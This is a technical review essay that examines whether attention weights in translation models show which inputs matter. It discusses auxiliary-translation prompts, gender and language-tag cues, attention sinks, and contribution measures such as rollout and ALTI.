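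The charts omit the share of attention that went to the generated text, so a reader can't tell whether the inputs together received most of the attention or only a small part. The caption also doesn't name the model, so it is unclear whether the charts and the word examples describe the same model.

### How much the auxiliary translations improve the scores

If attention to the auxiliary translations explains the improvement, those translations should account for much of it. Lim and colleagues trained models on prompts with different parts missing, so their scores can be used to check this. The third model below, PaLM 2 XXS-NTL, is the smallest PaLM 2 student after additional training on text in more than 1,000 languages. The scores are chrF averages over all 201 target languages.

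| Inputs besides the English sentence | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | PaLM 2 XXS-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34.4 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Draft | 44.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Five related languages, no draft | not run | 42.9 | 44.4 |
| Draft and five unrelated languages | not run | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| Draft and five related languages | 45.1 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Draft and twenty related languages | 45.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

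Gemma 2B, the model in all three word examples, improved by 9.7 points when it received the draft and by only another 1.0 when it also received the five auxiliary translations. The examples all involve words missing from the draft, so they may explain the last 1.0 point, but they don't explain the first 9.7.

The auxiliary translations might have helped Gemma 2B more if there had been no draft to provide the same words. Lim and colleagues tested the other two models without the draft and concluded that Mufu's performance is "predominantly driven by multilingual candidates", meaning the auxiliary translations. The results for PaLM 2 XXS-NTL support this conclusion, with 44.4 from the auxiliary translations alone and 42.5 from the draft alone. But Gemma 7B scored higher with the draft (46.3) than with the auxiliary translations (42.9), which does not support it.

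How much an input adds depends on what the prompt already contains. One way to account for this is to average the gain from adding the auxiliary translations with and without the draft in the prompt. By this measure, they account for 4.9 of the 7.9 points that PaLM 2 XXS-NTL gained from the full five-language prompt, but only about 2.0 of Gemma 7B's 7.3 points. On a second test set, of news sentences, adding them to the draft raised Gemma 7B's score only from 43.2 to 43.4.

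An average over 201 languages may understate how much auxiliary translations help low-resource languages. For the 113 targets that Lim and colleagues class as low-resource or very low-resource, Gemma 7B beat the teacher for 71.6% of them with the draft alone and for 81.0% with five auxiliary translations as well. The difference supports their broader argument for including related languages. But they publish scores for individual languages only for the version with twenty auxiliary translations, so readers can't check whether Acehnese or Mizo, for instance, gained from the five inputs in the charts.

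Without its additional training, PaLM 2 XXS-NTL scored 41.7 with the draft and 41.9 with five auxiliary translations added, and it did slightly worse with ten or twenty. With the training, adding the five translations raised its score by 4.6 points. Copying a string from the prompt should require little knowledge of the language, so if the gains came from indiscriminate copying, the two models should have benefited more equally. It seems more likely that a model has to know something about the auxiliary languages or the target to tell which words to take and how to adapt them. Lim and colleagues attribute the weaker model's results to its limited capacity, but the two models are the same size.

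These comparisons are also limited because each row of the table comes from a separately trained model. The score of a model trained without a draft shows how well a model can learn to translate without one, but not how much a model trained with a draft depends on it. To measure that dependence, a researcher would have to remove the draft from the input of the model trained to use it. The same applies to each auxiliary translation.

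For a developer, the scores are still more useful than the attention charts. The five-language prompt costs about six times as much to run as the baseline, partly because the teacher model must first generate all the translations. The draft alone gives Gemma 2B most of the benefit, but PaLM 2 XXS-NTL would lose more than half of it without the related languages.

### Unrelated languages and faulty translations

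Lim and colleagues also kept the draft but replaced the five related languages with Dutch, Russian, French, Chinese and Spanish. This added 0.4 points over the draft alone for PaLM 2 XXS-NTL and 0.1 for Gemma 7B, compared with 4.6 and 0.9 for the five related languages. The teacher translates into French or Dutch far better than into most low-resource languages, so translation accuracy does not explain the difference.

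A good French translation conveys the meaning of the English sentence, and might resolve an ambiguous word as *Flussufer* does, but few of its word forms would suit a sentence in Acehnese or Swati. If the models had used auxiliary translations mainly to establish the meaning, the French should have helped more than it did. The result therefore fits transferring forms, the explanation given for *Keupulôh*, better than matching meanings, the explanation given for *berah*.

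This doesn't settle whether the model copies, because related languages often share word order and idioms as well as vocabulary, and a model could use the shared word order and idioms without copying the form of any word. Some of the 201 target languages are also related to French, Spanish, Dutch or Russian, so the "unrelated" languages were sometimes related.

Lim and colleagues do not report attention shares for this run, which would have been a good test of the method. If the model had attended to the French translation about as much as it attends to Indonesian, while gaining almost nothing from it, the charts could not be used to tell which inputs are useful. Low attention to the French would have strengthened the case for using the charts. When Lim and colleagues added the five high-resource languages to a prompt that already had twenty related ones, the score of PaLM 2 XXS-NTL fell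 from 48.4 to 47.1. They say the added languages distracted the model from more informative translations, a claim about attention that they could have checked.

Some of the auxiliary translations were bad enough to do harm. In a prompt for translating a sentence about bird flu into Lingala, a language of central Africa, the Umbundu translation repeats the word *tsiku* over and over, and the Chokwe translation does the same with *cindji*. Most of the Mufu students translated into Lingala worse overall than the baseline models, which saw only the English. According to Lim and colleagues, three or more bad translations are enough to make the prompt a distraction. A poor choice of languages was less often a problem. URIEL had no data on 28 of the target languages, so they received random auxiliary languages, and this consistently hurt only four of them.

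The losses in Lingala are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the trained models improve a translation by "drawing only from informative context". The models did this when they discarded the repetitive draft in the Jamaica example, but evidently they can't always do it. The losses are also some of the better evidence that auxiliary translations affect the output at all, since in Lingala the models with more inputs did worse than those with fewer. All the attention examples come from cases that Lim and colleagues count as successes, so we don't know whether the models attended to the loops of *tsiku* and *cindji* when they went wrong.

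## Attention to glosses, gender cues and language tags

The Mufu bar charts show how much attention each input received, but they don't compare good translations with bad ones. If attention to a helpful input reflects how much the model uses it, the model should attend to it more when it translates correctly. Studies of smaller inputs, such as a definition, a pronoun or a language label, can test this.

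### A gloss beside an idiom

Ye and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, a decoder-only model, to name the idiom in one language that corresponds to an idiom in another. One version of the prompt contained only the source idiom. The other added an English gloss from Wiktionary, such as "blindly follow others" for the French *mouton de Panurge* ("Panurge's sheep"). Two people classified 189 intelligible outputs for each version. They judged 123 correct with the gloss and 53 without it. Word-for-word translations fell from 60 to 6 when the gloss was added. An English gloss can't supply the words of a Polish or Chinese idiom, so when the target language wasn't English, the model must have used the meaning of the gloss rather than its wording.

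The attention results are much less striking. The gloss attention ratio is the share of attention on the gloss while the model writes the idiom, without dividing by length. Its median was 0.07 for correct outputs and 0.06 for wrong ones. Cliff's δ, the probability that a random correct output has the higher ratio minus the probability that a random wrong one does, was 0.24. Ignoring ties, the correct output would have the higher ratio in 62% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (q = 0.026), but it's too small to use attention in a single case to tell whether the model rendered the idiom correctly. The attention share of the source idiom had a median of 0.03 in both groups and did not differ significantly between them (δ = −0.10, q = 0.250).

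Even the small difference for the gloss may come from gloss length, because summing attention weights without adjusting for length tends to give longer glosses higher totals. If idioms with longer definitions were also easier to translate, the difference could appear without any link between attention and translation success.

Thirty of the wrong outputs were paraphrases, which gave the right meaning without using an idiom. Their median ratio was 0.07, the same as for correct outputs. The median was 0.06 for the 30 outputs with a wrong meaning and 0.05 for the 6 literal translations. These differences were not reliable (q = 0.269), and six literal translations are too few to conclude much from. A model that paraphrases the gloss has evidently used it, so a better test of the ratio would compare the 153 outputs that had the right meaning with the 36 that did not.

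*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) found that encoder-decoder models gave clearly less cross-attention to an idiom's noun when they paraphrased the idiom than when they translated it word for word. Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern when it had no gloss. The idiom's median share of attention was slightly higher for paraphrases (0.06) than for literal translations (0.05).

Changing the gloss gives more direct evidence than measuring the attention it receives. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models, including Qwen3-8B, false definitions of 150 common Mandarin nouns, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer". The models used the false meaning in 75% of their English translations. In cases where a model had given the usual translation without the definition, the figure was still 72%. Wu and colleagues didn't need to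 measure attention, and did not, because "apple" in place of "programmer" can hardly have come from anywhere but the prompt.

### The pronoun that reveals a person's gender

English "librarian" can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian requires a choice between *il bibliotecario* and *la bibliotecaria*. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", only the pronoun shows the librarian's gender. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues used such sentences from the WinoMT test set to study three decoder-only models with seven billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on multilingual and parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions.

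Each sentence was paired with one that differed only in the pronoun, and a model passed only if it gave the profession the right gender in both. This guards against lucky guesses, since a model that always makes librarians female gets one sentence in each pair right. For every head, Manna and colleagues measured the attention weight from the translated profession to the English pronoun, averaged over the tokens of the profession and its article. They used 195 passed pairs per model and focused on the sentences with feminine pronouns, which drew more attention. On this measure, two heads in layer 15 stood out.

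TowerInstruct's prompt contains extra formatting tokens, which could have affected the comparison across models by changing how much attention was available for everything else. To check this, the researchers added up the attention that went to the whole prompt while each model wrote the profession. The total was between 0.77 and 0.78 in all three models. This rules out the possibility that one model attended more to the pronoun simply because it attended more to its prompt and less to its own output. The formatting tokens may still have taken attention from the source sentence, because they count as part of the prompt. The total also isn't broken down by head, so it may not hold for the two heads in question.

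The second check tested whether these heads attend to any pronoun, regardless of which word the model is writing. Every WinoMT sentence also mentions a person the pronoun doesn't refer to, like the analyst in the example. If the heads help determine the librarian's gender, they should attend to "she" when the model writes *la bibliotecaria* and give it little weight when the model writes the word for the analyst. The table gives the average weights on the feminine pronoun for both people.

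| Model | Pairs passed | Head 10, person described | Head 10, other person | Head 25, person described | Head 25, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 13.1% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Comparing the two professions is a good control because the pronoun and the sentence stay the same and only the word being translated changes. A token that attracts attention because of its position or frequency would attract it from both professions. The heads evidently distinguish the person described from the other one. The Mufu charts can't show a comparable distinction for any of their inputs.

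It is less clear whether the models use this information to choose the gender. From Llama2 to TowerBase, attention rose by about half in head 10 and by a third in head 25, while the proportion of pairs passed fell slightly. From TowerBase to TowerInstruct, that proportion tripled, but attention barely changed. Subtracting the control removes even the small rise in head 10, since the difference between the two people is 0.15 in both models. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to find the pronoun during the further training and to use it during the instruction training. The figures fit this account, but they fit equally well if the choice of gender depends mostly on other heads or on later processing. Disabling the two heads would help decide between these explanations.

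The study also lacks the comparison that Ye and colleagues made. All its attention figures come from pairs that the models passed, so they can't show whether the heads attend less to the pronoun when a model gets the gender wrong. Averaging attention over the tokens of the article and noun is also a problem, because only the article marks the gender in *la governante* ("the housekeeper").

The weaker attention to masculine pronouns is harder to interpret as a sign that the model uses them less. In the same pairs, the model also had to translate the masculine version correctly. When "they" replaced the pronoun, Llama2 chose a masculine form in 85% of the cases where the software could identify a gender, and TowerInstruct did so in 75%. A model with this strong a masculine default can write *il bibliotecario* with little information from "he".

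Attention weights can also fail to show a cue's influence when that influence is indirect. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of three encoder-decoder models, found no notable pattern in the cross-attention to the pronoun, again using only pairs that the models had passed. Inside the encoder, however, attention from the profession to the pronoun was clearly higher in some heads than the 0.08 expected from an even spread over 13 words. The encoder had probably added the gender to its vector for "librarian" before the decoder used that vector. Someone who looked only at the cross-attention would have concluded that the model did not use "she".

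### A language tag with little attention

García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data*, removed an input that had received little attention and measured how much worse the translations became. They trained three decoder-only models, called PLUME, only on sentence pairs that matched Catalan with one of eight other languages. The models have two billion parameters each and differ in vocabulary size. A PLUME prompt consists of a standard first token, a tag for the source language, the source sentence and a tag for the target language.

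The measure was coverage, which is not an attention share. For one head, let a(t) be the total weight that output position t gives to some part of the prompt. The coverage of that part is

Σₜ a(t)²

summed over all output positions. Coverage therefore grows with the length of the translation, and the squaring magnifies differences. In a translation of 30 tokens, a constant share of 0.5 gives a coverage of 7.5, while a constant share of 0.1 gives only 0.3, so a share five times as large has 25 times the coverage.

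In the PLUME model with the smallest vocabulary, the source tag had an average coverage of 0.56, the lowest of any part of the prompt. The first token's coverage was 18.5 times higher. If the shares of attention were constant, the tag would get about a quarter as much attention as the first token, since the square root of 18.5 is 4.3, which is low but not negligible.

García Gilabert and colleagues tested whether the tag mattered by replacing it with a second copy of the first token, which kept every other token in its usual position. Across all source languages combined, BLEU fell by 8% to 9% in each of the three models. It changed by less than 0.5% for Spanish sources and less than 2% for Catalan, but fell by 20% to 26% for English, 13% to 20% for French and 11% to 17% for Basque. The duplicate token may itself have disturbed the models, but that can't account for the losses in English,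 because Spanish and Catalan sentences got the same replacement and lost almost nothing.

So low attention to the tag did not mean that the models could do without it. Coverage counts only attention from the translation, but the source sentence comes after the tag and can also attend to it. Its tokens may pick up the language from the tag in the early layers and pass it on, much as "librarian" could carry the gender of "she". The tag also conveys only one fact, so the model does not need to attend to it again for every output token.

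Although the average loss was large, the tag isn't always essential. A Spanish sentence usually contains enough Spanish words to identify its language without the tag. García Gilabert and colleagues suggest that the models depend more on the tag for languages that are less related to Catalan or less common in the training data. Relatedness can't be the whole reason, because German lost only 3% to 8%, much less than French. The published coverage figure is an average over all translation directions, so it doesn't show whether English tags received more attention than Spanish ones. If they did, coverage might still be a rough guide to which languages need the tag.

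High coverage was also an unreliable sign of importance. In Spanish-to-Catalan translation, the researchers could disable 64 heads, almost half of the total, without hurting BLEU, even though these heads held 59% of the target tag's coverage. Much of the attention to that tag was therefore unnecessary, at least while the remaining heads could still attend to it.

According to *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025), models sometimes translate into the wrong language because the many source tokens dilute attention to the target-language tag. The paper's method adds artificial tokens for the target language, as many as there are source tokens, and blocks the translation from attending to the source directly. This reduces the errors, but it also forces all information from the source through the new tokens, so the improvement doesn't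 show that dilution caused the errors.

### Distances between languages

Zhao and colleagues used attention for a different purpose, to measure how far apart languages are. They had M2M-100 translate English news sentences and kept the 81 target languages with acceptable translations. For each pair of languages, they compared the averaged attention over the English tokens using the Wasserstein-2 distance. This measure finds the way of rearranging one distribution into the other that minimizes the average squared distance the attention moves, then takes the square root of that average. If one distribution were an exact copy of the other shifted by one token, the distance would be 1. They then averaged the distances over all layers and sentences.

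Many of the results agree with what linguists know. Czech and Slovak are 0.91 apart, and the Romance and Slavic languages form compact groups. Hindi is closer to Urdu (1.27) than Urdu is to Persian (1.49), although Urdu and Persian share a script. But Hebrew and Vietnamese, which are unrelated, are only 1.33 apart, while Belarusian and Russian are 1.90 apart. Tamil is at least 2.53 from every other language, which Zhao and colleagues link to M2M-100's poor translations into Tamil.

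These distances can't show that a model matches words by meaning. Suppose that when it translates "The doctor closed the window" into Catalan, it attends to "window" while writing *doctora* and to "doctor" while writing *finestra*. Averaging over the output keeps only how much attention each English word received, so the result is the same as if the model had matched both words correctly, and the distance between the two cases is zero.

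The method also never measures attention between the two languages it compares. A small distance between Indonesian and Javanese would mean that M2M-100 spreads its attention over an English sentence similarly when translating into either language. This would not show that a model given an Indonesian translation in its prompt would match the Indonesian words with Javanese ones, as Mufu prompts are meant to encourage. At most, the distances indicate that the model treats whole sentences in the two languages similarly.

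Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the distances must reflect cognates (words with a common ancestor) and other shared vocabulary. Yet the calculation uses only weights on English tokens, so the spelling of the target words can affect it only indirectly, by changing where the model attends. Grammar could produce similar groupings. For Vietnamese, languages with the same basic order of subject, verb and object were closer on average than the others (1.41 against 1.73), even after the researchers excluded related languages and those in close contact. There was no such effect for Japanese.

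Tokens without content could also distort the distances. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined NLLB-200, another multilingual encoder-decoder model, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into four African languages. The end-of-sentence token received 78% of the cross-attention for Swahili and 87% for Kikuyu, though both are Bantu languages. If the rest were spread evenly over a sentence of 22 tokens, this difference alone would put the two languages at a distance of more than 2, greater than the distance between Hebrew and Vietnamese. M2M-100 may behave differently, but Zhao and colleagues' formula covers every input token, including the last. Mutisya and Mugane remove such tokens and rescale the remaining weights before they compare languages.

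A training experiment offers some evidence on whether the distances capture anything specific to a pair of languages. Zhao and colleagues trained M2M-100 further on Pashto, Marathi and Icelandic, penalizing it whenever its attention departed from the pattern for a related language, such as Persian for Pashto. The penalty improved the translations. Spanish and Arabic patterns also generally helped, by similar amounts, although the related language gave the most consistent results. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from patterns that many languages share.

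## Why a high attention weight may carry little information

NLLB-200 gives most of its cross-attention to the marker at the end of the source sentence. This marker is the same in every sentence, so either it has gathered information from the words before it or the weights overstate its importance. An attention weight only scales a value vector before the vectors are summed. The vector's effect on the output also depends on its length, the information it holds by that point, and what the receiving position already held.

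### The length and direction of value vectors

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a token whose value vector has length 0.05. The token contributes a vector of length 0.04. Another token has a weight of only 0.2, but its value vector has length 2, so it contributes a vector of length 0.4, ten times as long. In a heatmap of the weights, the first token would appear to matter four times as much as the second.

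Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution instead of the weight. A head's result for position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and f turns that vector into a value and applies the head's output matrix. Their norm-based measure is ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of what position j adds to the sum.

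They first applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT gives a lot of attention to the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors at this marker tend to be shortest in the heads where the weights are highest (rank correlation −0.69), so the high weights and short vectors largely cancel out. Commas and full stops show the same pattern more weakly (−0.25), and ordinary words show almost none (−0.06). Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights are about the same, so a heatmap can also exaggerate the role of words like "the".

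In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues linked each English word to the German word with the highest score, using either attention weights or norms, and compared the links with human ones. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms. These rates come from the row that produces the English word, which is the right one for studying copying. With the later row, they fell to 29.8% and 25.0%.

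Even the length of a token's vector can misrepresent its contribution, because vectors can cancel each other. Suppose one token contributes a vector of length 1.2 and another contributes a vector of length 0.8 in exactly the opposite direction. The result has a length of 0.4. Measured by length, the tokens account for 60% and 40% of the contributions, but the second has cancelled most of the first. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying three numbers: the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The products sum to 1 and can be negative. In the example, they are 3 and −2.

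To compare these measures, they removed the value vectors that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse four decoder-only models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, norm-based measures came next, and plain attention weights did worst. They left attention sinks out of the main comparison because removing these tokens does disproportionate damage.

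### Context mixing

At the start, the vector at each position represents a single token. Each layer then adds information from other positions. After several layers, the vector at the Spanish word *ventana* may also contain information from the English "window" and the surrounding Spanish words. If a later layer attends to that position, the weight shows which position the model read from but not which word supplied the information.

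Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed the problem in a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown word" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The attention weights in the first layer ranked the tokens much as this test did, with an average correlation of 0.69. In the other five layers the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

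Translation encoders mix information too. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated how much of each encoder output came from the token at the same position: 41% in a six-layer German–English model and 47% in M2M-100. Mixing is therefore incomplete, but over half of the information the decoder gets from a position comes from elsewhere in the sentence. Papi and colleagues have measured the harm this mixing does in speech models.

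In a decoder-only model, each position can receive information only from earlier ones. The English source comes first in a Mufu prompt, so its positions can't contain anything from the translations that follow. The draft comes last, so its positions can contain information from everything before it. When Gemma 2B attended to the Indonesian *Kesepuluh* before writing *Keupulôh*, it may have retrieved the meaning of the English "Tenth" or the form of the Javanese *Sepuluh*, which both appeared earlier in the prompt.

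### The residual connection

The model adds the result of an attention step to the vector already at that position, through a residual connection, rather than replacing it. Since attention weights always sum to 1, you can't tell from them whether the addition was large or small compared with the existing vector.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions in one layer of BERT. The estimate was 97% using attention weights alone and 85% using norms. Including the residual connection and normalisation lowered it to 19%. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it was 16%.

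These figures may not carry over to translation. BERT's input is mostly intact words, which it has to preserve, whereas a decoder receives the previous word at each position and has to predict the next one. BERT also mixes in more context at masked positions, where it has to predict the missing word. In addition, the figures describe single layers, and small additions of context accumulate over many layers.

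For a translation model, the residual connection matters because it carries the text already generated. After writing "ladies and", a model can probably produce "gentlemen" without using the source again. In an encoder-decoder model, the cross-attention weights at that step still sum to 1 over the source tokens.

### Attention sinks in encoder-decoder models

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a German–English model five times from different random starting points. Each time, one of the last source tokens ended up with a value vector of almost zero length. This token was the end-of-sentence marker in four of the models and the final full stop in the other.

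Attending to the final source tokens lets the decoder skip the source. The head's weights must still sum to 1, but the head adds almost nothing to the existing vector, which the residual connection passes on nearly unchanged. To check this interpretation, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little noise to either the source or the translation so far and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. Words such as "gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, and attention for these words fell on the final tokens.

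For nearly half of the adpositions (words like "by" and "for"), more than 0.5 of the attention went to the final source tokens, compared with 24% of nouns and 7% of numerals. The same often happened for the final pieces of split words, because the earlier pieces already made them predictable. Attention to a sink therefore suggests that the model was relying on its own output. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues later found that, in almost every layer, the residual connection contributed more when more attention went to the end marker.

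Mutisya and Mugane found much larger sinks in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. The table shows how the model divided its cross-attention when translating the same 1,000 English sentences into four languages.

| Target language | Content tokens | Punctuation | Language tags | Special tokens, almost entirely the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
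| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

"Content" here means all tokens except special tokens, tags and punctuation, so it includes words like "the". In a smaller test with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17% to 20% of the attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Mutisya and Mugane give ranges of 30% to 35% for content and 40% to 45% for the language tag. Neither range is consistent with the measurements in the table.

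They suggest that the end marker attracts attention because it appears in every sentence. That can't be the full explanation, because the English language tag does too and receives about 2% of the attention. They add that the end marker's position may make it a natural boundary marker, but they did not test this.

### Filtering out the sinks

Mutisya and Mugane's remedy is to set the weights of all non-content tokens to zero and rescale the rest. If aⱼ is the weight on source token j, and mⱼ is 1 for a content token and 0 for any other, the filtered weight is

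aⱼ* = aⱼmⱼ / Σₖ aₖmₖ

They filter the weights for each head, layer and output position before averaging. For example, suppose the end marker has a weight of 0.85, punctuation and tags together have 0.03, and the two content words have 0.09 and 0.03. Filtering removes everything but the content words and rescales their weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

The filter makes it easier to see which words the model distinguishes but hides how little attention they received. After filtering, a head that gave the words 12% of its attention counts as much as one that gave them all of it. If the large weight on the end marker meant that the head was skipping the source, the filtered weights describe differences that hardly affected the output. Reporting the discarded share alongside the filtered weights would keep this information.

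The filter also assumes that the discarded tokens contribute nothing, but Mutisya and Mugane did not measure value vectors in NLLB-200. The end marker probably has short value vectors there, since Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues found them in M2M-100. The assumption is riskier for language tags. When García Gilabert and colleagues replaced the source tag in PLUME, translation quality fell, although the tag had received little attention.

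Filtering also changed the comparison between forced and free translation. Mutisya and Mugane scored each sentence by averaging its attention over the output positions and computing the cosine similarity between that average and a uniform distribution. This score, which they call "similarity", measures how evenly attention is spread over the source tokens. A score of 100% means that every source token received the same average attention.

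| Output | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reference | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Free generation | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| Difference in percentage points | 8.0 | 16.9 |

Mutisya and Mugane report a lower score when the model generates freely, which means that its attention is more concentrated, although they conclude that it is "more diffuse".

The gap between free generation and forced translation widened after filtering mostly because both scores nearly doubled. Free generation scored 22% below forced translation before filtering and 24% below it afterwards. The two modes still differ, so attention collected from forced references may not represent what happens when the model writes its own translation.

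### Attention sinks in language models

Sinks also occur in the decoder-only models that now receive prompts with several translations. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), they appear in models of all sizes, usually at the first token, and mainly store excess attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, sinks have much shorter value vectors than typical tokens.

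A sink at the start of the prompt lies outside the auxiliary inputs, so a researcher can exclude it easily. But sinks also occur later in the prompt. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies one at the first token of a text and another at the eleventh, again with short value vectors. A later sink like this could fall inside an auxiliary input and make that input look important.

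*Salute the Classic* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to translate from German and plotted the attention for one sentence, averaged over all 32 layers. The German was *Heute gehe ich in den Park* and the English was "Today, I'm going to the park". Every English token, including "Today" and "park", attended most to the German *in*. The paper concluded that averaged attention weights can't provide word alignments for this model.

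However, they interpret *in* as an anchor rather than an empty sink. An anchor is a position where the model has gathered information about the whole sentence for later use. In that case the weights would be high because the position is informative, though not about the word *in*. The weights alone can't distinguish an anchor from a sink. Measuring the value vectors and looking at more than one sentence would help.

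*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, in which some image tokens attract attention whatever the question. In four of the models, these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the most affected layer but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Their keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the main attention sink in the text. When the researchers gave that key to eight randomly chosen image tokens, those tokens received more than 90% of the attention within the image.

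They then removed the shared direction from the sinks' keys. Most of the attention moved back to the sink in the text, and the models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Comparing keys in the same way could reveal a sink inside a draft or an Indonesian translation.

Gemma 4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the sink at the start of the text, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary length and dominate the output of those layers, so discarding these tokens would remove information the model uses. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a sink with a long value vector can strongly affect many positions.

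Even a sink with a short value vector may have a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and they argue that the sink suppresses weak, unwanted information from the rest of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by the mismatch between the attention it receives and its contribution, so a high weight alone is never enough to identify one.

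### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input tokens. For each layer, they average the attention matrix W over heads and combine it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

They then multiply these matrices from the last layer, L, down to the first:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each entry of R is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input token to a position in the last layer, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. In the verb experiment, rollout at the sixth layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the results of replacing tokens, compared with 0.29 for that layer's attention weights.

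Rollout accounts for context mixing, but it always gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, whereas the measured share from other positions in BERT is about 19%. It also leaves out value vectors, so a sink's weight of 0.8 counts in full in every product.

### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication but replaced the attention weights with estimates of what each token contributes. Their method is called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). For each position, they split the attention step's output into one vector per input position, plus a constant term. These vectors include the effects of the weights, values and normalisation, and the vector for the position itself also includes the residual connection.

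ALTI then measures how close each of these vectors is to the total. Let y be the total, tⱼ the part from position j, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score of position j is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁)

and dividing by the sum of all the scores gives its contribution. Suppose the total is (3, 1), made up of the parts (2.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Their scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the contributions are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The last part could belong to a sink with a high attention weight and an empty value vector, and ALTI correctly gives it nothing.

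The contributions for all positions form a matrix C for each layer, and the product

R = C_L · … · C₂ · C₁

traces them back to the input. In an invented case, a two-layer decoder-only model receives three tokens: the English "window", the Spanish *ventana* and a colon. It will write the Catalan *finestra* after the colon. Each row below shows where the vector at one position comes from in each layer.

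| Position | Layer 1: "window" | Layer 1: *ventana* | Layer 1: colon | Layer 2: "window" | Layer 2: *ventana* | Layer 2: colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "window" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *ventana* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Colon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the second layer, the colon draws mainly on *ventana* (0.6) and hardly at all on "window" (0.1). But the position of *ventana* already contains a lot of information from "window". The total contribution of "window" to the colon is

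0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.49

and the contribution of *ventana* is

0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.27

The colon itself contributes the remaining 0.24. Someone who looked only at the last layer would credit the Spanish word, although the English word contributed nearly twice as much.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà tested ALTI on BERT and two similar models by deleting the tokens it ranked highest. A larger drop in the probability of the model's original answer means that the answer depended more on the deleted tokens. When BERT judged whether film reviews were positive, the average drop was 0.32 for ALTI, 0.07 for rollout and 0.22 for the best method based on gradients.

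Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues extended ALTI to cross-attention in ALTI+, which treats the output of cross-attention as a sum of contributions from the encoder's outputs and the residual connection. It traces the encoder's part back to the source words and the residual part back to the translation so far. This gives a single set of shares over both texts, which raw cross-attention can't provide. In one test, they disturbed the start of the translation until the model wrote fluent text unrelated to the source, and the source's contribution fell, as it should have.

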